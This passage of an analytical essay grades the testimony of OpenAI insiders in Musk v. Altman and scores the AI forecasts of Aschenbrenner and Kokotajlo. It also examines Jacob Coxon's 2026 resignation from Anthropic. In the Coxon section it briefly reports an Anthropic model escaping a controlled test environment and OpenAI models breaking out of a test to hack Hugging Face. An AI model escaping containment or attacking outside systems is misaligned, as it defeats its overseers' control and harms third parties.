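Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then went through the memo asking who had told him each thing and whether he had checked it.

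| Allegation in the memo | How Sutskever knew | Whom he had not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Altman's statements to him, first-hand | Not covered |
| Altman would neither accept nor reject demands by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to run all research and have Brockman dismissed | He was a party to the dispute but did not know the exact demands | Not covered |
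| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once led, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying the OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
| Stripe, the payments company, had in effect fired Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman lied to Murati about whether the lawyer Jason Kwon thought a model needed a safety review | Murati, with screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei, another Anthropic co-founder, against Murati | Murati | Not covered |
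| Altman retaliated against Murati for criticising him | Screenshots from Murati | Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |

Only the first two allegations rest even partly on what Sutskever himself saw. When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people named, he said it hadn't occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" Murati.

The Y Combinator claim passed through the most people. Even if Lightcap had first-hand knowledge, and he, Murati and Sutskever each passed on information with a reliability of 0.8, the claim would have reached the directors with a reliability of about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, wrote in May 2024 that it had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI. Graham is a long-standing supporter of Altman, but he had first-hand knowledge of the events.

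On the safety review, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through OpenAI's deployment safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". But he also said he had learned no facts that changed his view.

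In fairness to Sutskever, the memo suggested people for the directors to interview, including Bob McGrew, who led research, and it attributed the Y Combinator story to Murati and Lightcap. He did not know whether the directors had contacted any of them. The directors could have used the memo as a list of leads, since the people it named worked at the company they oversaw.

The deposition also changes how to read Toner's interview. The two executives she mentioned were evidently Sutskever and Murati, and a listener in May 2024 would probably have counted them as two witnesses whose accounts the screenshots supported. Each had first-hand experience of Altman, but on most of the episodes Eddy asked about, Murati was the only witness and had also chosen the documents. Sutskever thought he had probably also shown her the finished memo.

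### Murati's evidence

Murati's role was partly public before she testified. When she resigned in September 2024, Fortune (2024) repeated a *New York Times* report that the board had used her criticism in forcing Altman out. In a recorded deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, she said under oath that Altman worried her because he told different people contradictory things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

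Murati's most specific example matched one in Sutskever's memo. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026), she had checked with Kwon and confirmed that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

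Murati heard both men herself, so her account is much better evidence than the memo. But Altman lied only if he knew what the lawyers thought, and he might have misunderstood Kwon or repeated something out of date. The best check would be Kwon's own sworn account or a written record of the legal advice.

Murati's testimony does not independently confirm the memo, because she was its source. In the earlier example of the skipped safety test, hearing a good witness through an intermediary raised a 20% suspicion to 57%, and hearing the witness directly raised it to 67%. A reader who believed Sutskever and then multiplied the odds by 8 again for Murati would reach more than 90% instead of the correct 67%. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes Musk's lawyers attacking Altman's credibility with testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner, which invited this error because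 the three sound like separate witnesses.

Murati's conduct in 2023 complicates her testimony. She supplied evidence against Altman, became interim chief executive when he left, and then worked to bring him back. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) thought her documents mostly made her story more confusing. Toner said that Murati had waited to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the wind. In June 2026 Murati said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly.

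Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and later backed his return, but changing sides does not retract an accusation. Someone can believe that a chief executive deceives people and also that removing him will destroy the company. Sutskever told the court he switched because "I didn't want it to be destroyed", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

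### Toner under oath and the question of safety

Toner repeated parts of her podcast account in a video deposition. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that she said the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns. She attributed it to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than a single act. She said again that she learned of ChatGPT from Twitter screenshots, but added that she was not surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed. That addition makes the claim more believable, because it plays down an episode she had used as an example against Altman.

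Neither her evidence about ChatGPT nor her knowledge of what Altman told her as a director depends on Murati or Sutskever. According to Field, she testified that the executives' concerns added to ones the board already had, so the directors' case rested on more than the memo.

Sutskever partly supported Toner's account of Altman's attempt to remove her. He said he had discussed her possible departure with Altman after her article appeared and had at one point favoured it. He remembered the article as praising Anthropic and considered it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. Because he was critical of her over the article, his confirmation that the conversation took place counts for more, but it does not show that Altman lied to other directors about it.

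The evidence conflicts, though perhaps only partly, with WilmerHale's conclusion that safety was not the reason for the dismissal. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* described the release of GPT-4 in India, the episode behind Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing, as one of the warning signs that led to the dismissal. Murati's example also concerned a safety process. The directors could have objected to being misled about safety reviews without thinking that any product was dangerous. In that case, Taylor's statement was accurate but left out something important.

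### The verdict

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the company's non-profit mission. He wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the non-profit $150 billion and to remove Altman and Brockman from their roles, according to 97.9 WEVE. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe".

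On 18 May 2026, the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jury did not reach his core claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk would appeal.

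The verdict should not change anyone's opinion of whether Altman was honest with his board, because the jury would have been about as likely to find that Musk sued too late either way. Even a decision on Musk's core claim would have concerned OpenAI's founding mission, not what Altman told Toner in 2022 or Murati in 2023.

### What each witness stood to gain

Sutskever had conflicting interests. He had a grievance against Altman, whom his memo accused of undermining him, and in 2024 he founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. But he had kept his OpenAI shares, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) reported that he gave that valuation in court. His accusations deserve extra weight because standing by them risked damaging a company in which he held such a large stake. His admission that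 he had not checked the memo is less clearly against his interest, because it embarrassed him but helped OpenAI's defence.

Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, which gives her a commercial reason to criticise OpenAI. That can't have affected the screenshots, because she collected them before Thinking Machines existed. In 2023 she had a different possible motive, since she stood to become chief executive, but her efforts to restore Altman make ambition a poor explanation.

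Toner and the other independent directors held no OpenAI equity. Eddy suggested that Toner had a different kind of interest by asking Sutskever about her links to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever also testified that within days of the dismissal the directors had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He was on the call with Anthropic's leaders but did not know who had proposed the merger. Talks held after the dismissal are weak evidence of why it happened, particularly because the company was by then in revolt.

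Sutskever also remembered Toner telling OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This suggests that conviction influenced her more than money did, and people with strong convictions may judge ambiguous conduct harshly.

The witnesses on the other side had at least as much to protect. Altman faced losing his job, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he had an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator. Brockman acknowledged holding shares worth around $30 billion. Musk owned xAI, a direct competitor, and had tried to buy OpenAI's assets in February 2025. The judge mostly refused his request to exclude evidence about xAI because Musk's "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue", according to the order published by Reason (2026).

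### What an oath adds to a podcast

A witness who knowingly lies under oath risks prosecution, but an oath doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Suppose the 10% chance that a good witness makes a false accusation consists of 6 percentage points for mistakes and 4 for lies. If the oath halves the lies, the total falls to 8%, the likelihood ratio rises from 8 to 10, and an accusation raises a 20% suspicion to 71% instead of 67%. Sutskever could have sincerely sworn to every page of his memo and still been wrong about Y Combinator.

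Cross-examination can also catch mistakes. If questioning confirmed that the witness had seen the event herself and cut the mistakes to 2 points, the total would be 4%, the ratio 20 and the probability 83%. Questioning that revealed hearsay would lower the probability. Any journalist could have asked Eddy's simple questions, but a podcast host has little reason to press a guest on who told her something, whereas an opposing lawyer is paid to find out.

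The trial also produced documents, and outsiders could check its evidence for themselves. The judge ordered lawyers to publish admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. each day, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman Mar 16 2026* (2026), and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) page offered live audio. WilmerHale had probably seen far more evidence than the jury, but outsiders got only the firm's conclusions.

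Sworn testimony also has gaps, because witnesses answer only what lawyers ask and may have forgotten what happened. Sutskever, questioned almost two years after the events, repeatedly said he did not remember. His lawyer told him not to say what his shares were worth, and the figure became public only when he testified in court seven months later.

News reports can also change what a witness said. Reuters's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) described a year of collecting evidence. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for a year and had collected screenshots when directors asked for them. The first version suggests a long campaign against Altman and the second does not. Bloomberg Government reported that Murati had complained about Musk, while Khaleej Times, which carried Reuters's report, reported the same complaint as being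 about Altman. A transcript or recording is worth finding when a conclusion depends on a few words.

### The grades

Outsiders had not seen the memo before the lawsuit, so the earliest assessments of its claims are those the directors could have made in 2023.

| Claim | Before the testimony | After it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board: a deliberative review came before the dismissal | C4 | C5 | Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced |
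| Board: Altman was not consistently candid with it | B3 | C2 | Toner gave sworn first-hand examples, but the directors had relied partly on an unchecked memo |
| Toner: she learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter | B2 | B2 | She repeated it under oath |
| Toner: Altman lied to directors to get her removed | C3 | C3 | Sutskever confirmed talk of removing her, but not the lie |
| Sutskever, then Murati: Altman misreported legal advice on a safety review | C3 | B2 | Murati described both conversations first-hand |
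| Sutskever: Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | D3 | D4 | The claim was third-hand, and Graham's account differs |
| Sutskever: Altman told him and Pachocki conflicting things | B3 | B3 | Only Sutskever's side is available |
| Taylor: concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal | C3 | C3 | Testimony about safety reviews points the other way, but the two may be compatible |
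| Press reports, then Sutskever: the board discussed a merger with Anthropic | C3 | B2 | He was on the call |

The board's letter grade fell because the directors turned out to be less careful than their statement implied, but the number rating for their main claim rose because it had more support than they had given the public. If they had published two or three first-hand examples in November 2023, employees and investors could have assessed the charge before deciding whether to demand Altman's return.

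## Forecasts by former OpenAI staff: Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo

A written record could in principle confirm Mira Murati's account of the legal advice, but no colleague or document can confirm a forecast before its date arrives. Until then, a former insider's prediction that AI will replace human researchers in 2027 stays at 6 on the Admiralty scale (truth cannot be judged), and outsiders have to rely on the forecaster's record and reasoning.

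Two former OpenAI employees, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, have made enough dated predictions to test. Aschenbrenner worked on the company's Superalignment team, and Kokotajlo refused to sign its exit agreement. Both left in April 2024.

### How to grade a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it gives a defined event, a date and a probability. Without a probability, the forecaster can claim success if the event happens and say it was only a possibility if it doesn't. Words such as "probably" are a poor substitute because readers disagree about what they mean, as the officers in Samet's study did.

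A forecaster's record is most informative when compared with someone else's. Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 20%. If it happens, the result favours the first person by a ratio of 60 / 20 = 3. If it doesn't, the result favours the second by 80 / 40 = 2. The ratios from unrelated questions multiply, so ten short-range predictions can distinguish two forecasters much better than one prediction about a distant date can.

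Claims about the present that support a forecast, such as how fast spending on computing power has been growing, can still receive ordinary two-part grades.

### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays in which he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Although he had recently left OpenAI, he wrote that the essays drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

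Aschenbrenner extrapolates growth in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. He estimated that larger budgets and better chips roughly tripled effective compute each year, and that better algorithms roughly tripled it again. Together they multiply it by about 10 each year, or about 10,000 over four years. Allowing for uncertainty, he expected a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, models had gone from roughly a preschooler's ability to a smart high-school student's, and he thought another jump of that size could produce an expert worker.

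*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which graded Aschenbrenner's main claims in mid-2026, found his estimate of growth "roughly supported". His claim that more compute will produce an expert worker is harder to check, because a model can do well on tests without being able to do a job. Two months after the essays appeared, Kannegieter objected to the 2027 date in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), arguing that its assumptions needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner also gave no probability, so a missed forecast at the end of 2027 would not clearly prove him wrong.

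*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of his forecasts, rates three of his claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Investment in data centres grew even faster than he predicted. He also expected AI models to master a difficult science test within a generation or two, and the scorecard reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 94.3% on it by 2026. He warned early that electricity would limit AI's growth, a view that later became the industry consensus.

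Aschenbrenner's clearest error was predicting that open models, which anyone can download, would fade as companies guarded their methods. In mid-2026 the best open models were only three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones. This weakens his case for treating AI companies' secrets as a national advantage, since a rival who can download a similar model within months has less reason to steal one. A commenter on the scorecard replied that the best models are still proprietary and that investors clearly value the lead.

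Revenue was also behind Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI sales would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leo do* (Harris, 2026) put the most generous figure at $60 billion in March. But the two evaluations are not independent, because Harris had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, do most of the analysis, and the scorecard also relied on Claude and cited Harris on revenue.

The AGI claim is still open, with about a year left. The evidence has moved in his favour since the scorecard appeared, as the AI Futures Project's November revision shows.

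### His dismissal and his fund

According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety research document, which the company regarded as leaking sensitive information. He had also sent the board a memo warning that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and he thought the dismissal was politically motivated. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that the concerns he had raised were not the reason he left.

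Both sides agree that he shared a document with outsiders, so this claim should be rated B2. They disagree about whether the document was sensitive and whether the memo influenced the decision. Only the document and the company's internal messages could settle these questions, so his explanation should be rated C3. None of this is evidence for or against compute growing tenfold a year.

Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, alongside the essays. Readers convinced by the essays might buy shares in AI companies or put money into the fund, and either would benefit him. He had this financial interest when he made his claims, unlike Vladimir Pasechnik, who founded his company a decade after his testimony. The fund is also evidence of Aschenbrenner's sincerity, because it shows he was willing to stake his career on his claims.

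The fund's returns are a poor measure of his forecasts, because borrowing can cause losses even if he is right about AI, and AI shares can rise even if he is wrong about AGI. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). That implies it was worth about 5.4 times its January value at the end of June (5.4 × 0.35 ≈ 1.89). It had borrowed to buy AI shares, and when they fell in July its lenders demanded more collateral, which forced it to sell much of its portfolio. By November he was considering borrowing again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026).

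### Kokotajlo's forecast from outside

Kokotajlo's best-known forecasting record predates his time at OpenAI. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a story he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, describes each year from 2022 to 2026. OpenAI hired him about a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He was less free to speculate in public while he worked there, and the sequel he had promised did not appear until after he left.

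In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded Kokotajlo's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine predictions fully right for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The grader spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and some of the predictions were vague, such as "the hype is building". The more specific technical predictions seemed to do better than those about society.

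Kokotajlo correctly predicted that developers in 2025 would focus less on making models bigger and more on running them for longer before they answered. He also predicted, wrongly, that AI propaganda would divide the internet into separate political camps. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked him how he had made his predictions. He said he had reasoned about the obvious next steps for existing technology, extrapolated published trends, and been lucky with some of the exact years.

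For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts for the coming year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Kokotajlo scores 67% by the same method, although he was forecasting up to three years ahead. The questions differed in difficulty and different people graded the two sets, so the gap could easily be due to grading.

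There is also a selection effect. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and the essay is famous partly because it turned out well. Even if a hundred people had guessed at random, one would have looked gifted afterwards. His next forecast is a fairer test because readers were watching him before they knew the results.

### AI 2027 and its authors' own marks

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, a fictional company automates its coding and then develops superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, all in 2027. The title suggested more certainty than the authors had. Eli Lifland, a co-author with a strong record in forecasting competitions, had a median forecast of 2031 for AGI.

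*AI 2027* included many numbers so that people could check them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. Their original method averaged by category. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75% from the start, but nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power, so they chose the less flattering figure.

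The forecasts in AI 2027 varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The second half of the scenario depends on AI speeding up software research, and the forecasters themselves estimated that this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. A defender of *AI 2027* replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast, which suggests that the models were becoming more useful in practice.

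Other critics focused on the statistical model behind the dates. An early version relied on a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, of the length of tasks AI can complete, counted in human working time. The model's dates depend heavily on how much easier each doubling of that length becomes. In the December 2025 version, if each doubling is as hard as the last, the "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, doesn't arrive until 2042. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that the method had "huge weaknesses" and added others.

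Outsiders' models can fail in the same way. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who did not work at an AI company, published an influential forecast in 2020 that got spending on computing power nearly right. But she assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, and the true figure was closer to 200%, according to a review quoted in a reader comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. That error alone made the dates from her elaborate model much too late.

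### The November 2026 revision

The forecast dates moved later during 2025, and by January 2026 Lifland's midpoint for AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task was 2035. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's midpoint for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the authors reported little change and felt "somewhat more confident".

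Less than three months later, they revised their forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They defined this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

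Their main reason was an estimate by METR, whose staff had studied Anthropic from the inside. The authors calculated from it that AI was progressing about 1.7 times faster than its historical pace, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. This one result would favor a forecaster who had given it 20% over the model by a likelihood ratio of at least 5. The authors tried to work out why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

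The forecasters were right to change their minds, but their new dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up at Anthropic of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters' simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their main model, adjusted to fit the METR result, gave February 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also thought many people were only now catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

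What happens by the end of 2027 will do little to settle this disagreement. If "likely" means 65% and Mowshowitz's figure is 45%, the arrival of such a system would favour the authors by a factor of only 1.4, and its absence would favour Mowshowitz by a factor of only 1.6. A deliberate slowdown, which the authors want, would make their forecast impossible to score. Published probabilities from both sides for several measurable results over the next six months would be more useful.

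### Who gains from a forecast

Aschenbrenner's fund gains when investors expect fast progress, and AI companies raising money have the same interest. But people can also gain by predicting danger. A frightening forecast brings an author readers and invitations to advise politicians, and an organisation that warns about AI attracts donors more easily when the threat seems close. Sceptics have reputations to protect too, which makes it hard for an economist who has said for years that AI is overrated to change position.

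A forecast of AGI by 2027 can serve both an investor's interests and a campaigner's, since it gives one a reason to buy and the other a reason to call for regulation. Their agreement on it is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their interests conflicted.

Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his OpenAI equity, so money is a poor explanation for his views. Reputation is a more plausible influence, because his best-known work, *AI 2027*, has a year in its title. In 2025 he and his co-authors moved their forecast to later dates, which undercut the title and is a good reason to think they were following the evidence. The November revision moved the forecast back towards 2027 and supported their call for a pause, so it deserves closer scrutiny. Readers can do some of that themselves, because the team published its methods and the probability its own model had given to the result.

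### Whether inside access helped

If working at an AI company makes people better forecasters, former insiders should beat outsiders on the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the best comparison, a survey in which 421 people forecast benchmark results for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, but they were mainly junior, and few can have known any laboratory's secrets. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks.

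| Forecast | Inside access | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021: by 2023, revenue will repay training costs within about a year | None | OpenAI's annual rate of revenue passed $2 billion; training cost over $100 million | Right |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: the chip shortage will start to ease in 2024 | None | It worsened | Wrong |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: open models will fade | Left OpenAI two months earlier | Three to six months behind in mid-2026 | Wrong |
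| Aschenbrenner, 2024: AI revenue will reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Left OpenAI two months earlier | At most $60 billion in March 2026 | Probably too high |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Kokotajlo had left a year earlier | 74.5% | Too high |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's revenue will reach a rate of $18 billion a year in 2025 | Kokotajlo had left a year earlier | About $20 billion | Nearly right |
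| Survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | Little or none | 80.9% | Too high |
| Survey: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI will together reach $16 billion a year | Little or none | $30.4 billion | Much too low |

*AI 2027* and the survey respondents both overestimated progress on SWE-bench. *AI 2027* forecast revenue much better, but this is weak evidence for inside knowledge, because it was written later and the survey had given its respondents an outdated starting figure. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is stronger evidence that forecasting well doesn't require inside knowledge, since he wrote it without any inside access. OpenAI may have hired him partly because he could already forecast well, in which case the job contributed little to his later accuracy.

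People still at the companies have also been wrong. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a few people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now. He thought excessive caution was a more common error, because many more people had dismissed AGI for years.

The survey also found that respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Accurate short-range forecasts show that a forecaster is careful, but they reveal little about who is right on when AGI will arrive. On his record, Kokotajlo earns a B for technical progress a year or two ahead, and a C for AGI dates and effects on society. Aschenbrenner earns a C for both, since he was right about investment and electricity but wrong about open models. Their claims about 2027 remain C6.

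Any advantage that inside access gave Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo will have faded quickly. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, or growing six- to eightfold a year. At that rate, it would have grown more than a hundredfold between April 2024, when Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo left OpenAI, and November 2026. If a company keeps its best model private for six months, a departing employee knows about half a year more than the public, and after that half year knows nothing extra about current models.

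But former insiders can keep their contacts. Kokotajlo told Collier that someone at OpenAI thought the product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users and sell subscriptions. The AI Futures Project also considers private conversations with company researchers, but gives them little weight because other researchers expect slower progress. Such reports are hearsay, and the people willing to talk to the project may be unusually worried. The project changed its view in November because of METR's published study, which outsiders could also read.

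## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, that "neither company is acting responsibly", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes much of the thread, reports that his first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Coxon's warning reached far more people than the forecasts by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, but it was much shorter, while they set out their forecasts at length so readers could examine the reasons.

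Some of Coxon's testimony was also a forecast, but the most useful part was about his colleagues' opinions, which insiders hear every day and outsiders hear only when staff choose to share them in public.

### What Coxon could see

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model gains its general abilities by learning to predict large amounts of text. This gave him a good view of how fast models were improving, but safety research was not part of his job. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he spent most of the three years at OpenAI.

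Coxon's claim that colleagues feared for humanity is an observation, because he heard them say so. The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* reprints an interview in which he told *TIME* that he had discussed leaving with many colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's course was very risky. He wrote in his thread that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear privately. But he also told *TIME* that OpenAI's staff leaked so much that candid discussion was difficult and executives' true views were hard to know. His evidence of private fear among leaders must therefore come mainly from his four months at Anthropic, although a reader of the thread would assume that it covered both companies and all three years.

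Coxon's claim that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic acts responsibly is an interpretation. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his reasons, which were that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake and that Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out. He also thought private firms should not decide alone to build such systems. A reader could accept all his facts and still agree with Anthropic that, if somebody is going to lead the race, it should be a careful company.

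Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what pressure would make it do later. People rarely volunteer facts that hurt their case, so he probably meant it. But his statement is weak evidence that Anthropic had cut no corners. Suppose a pretraining researcher has a 30% chance of noticing a serious lapse within four months. If he notices nothing, a 20% suspicion that there was one should fall only to about 15%. The Next Web also listed two events that Coxon was not there to see because they happened before he joined. In February Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models, and in April a version of its Mythos model escaped a controlled test environment. It is arguable whether either counts as cutting a corner.

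He forecast that events would soon be out of control. In the interview that The Bhutanese reprinted, he called this "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people acted. In November he told students that they had about a year to contribute before AI took over its own development, which puts that change near the end of 2027.

When *TIME* asked Coxon what he had seen, he said there had been no single breakthrough. He mentioned recent progress in mathematics, where OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem after running about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. He also mentioned the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. Both were public knowledge, so an outsider could weigh them as well as he could. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* argued that it would be reckless to dismiss people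 who see unreleased models. That argument would be stronger if any of them had described something an unreleased model did.

### What serving staff confirmed

Within a day, current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

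These statements are excellent evidence of what some staff believe. Hubinger is the best source on his own opinion, and all three could have said nothing. The statements raise Coxon's claim about his colleagues from 2 to 1 for Anthropic's safety researchers. They are weaker evidence about "the people building AI" in general, because staff who thought Coxon was exaggerating had little reason to contradict a departing colleague in front of 100 million people.

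The claim was also less surprising than the coverage suggested. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Nolan noted that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified a loss of human control. Hubinger's figure is more alarming than the survey's because it covers only ten years.

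Anthropic's staff are poor witnesses to whether the belief is right, because people worried about AI founded the company and it attracts others who share the worry. Suppose 90% of people in Hubinger's position would hold his view if the danger were serious and 70% would hold it if the danger were slight. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so his view should raise a reader's estimate that the danger is serious from 5% to just over 6%. Hearing the same view from three such people should not move the reader three times as far, because they work together and read the same research.

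Hamiel (2026) makes a harsher version of this point in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, where he calls the extinction claim preposterous and blames it on the atmosphere inside the companies. If he is right about the atmosphere, readers should give the staff's opinions little weight. The opinions could still be true, since people can absorb true beliefs from their colleagues as easily as false ones.

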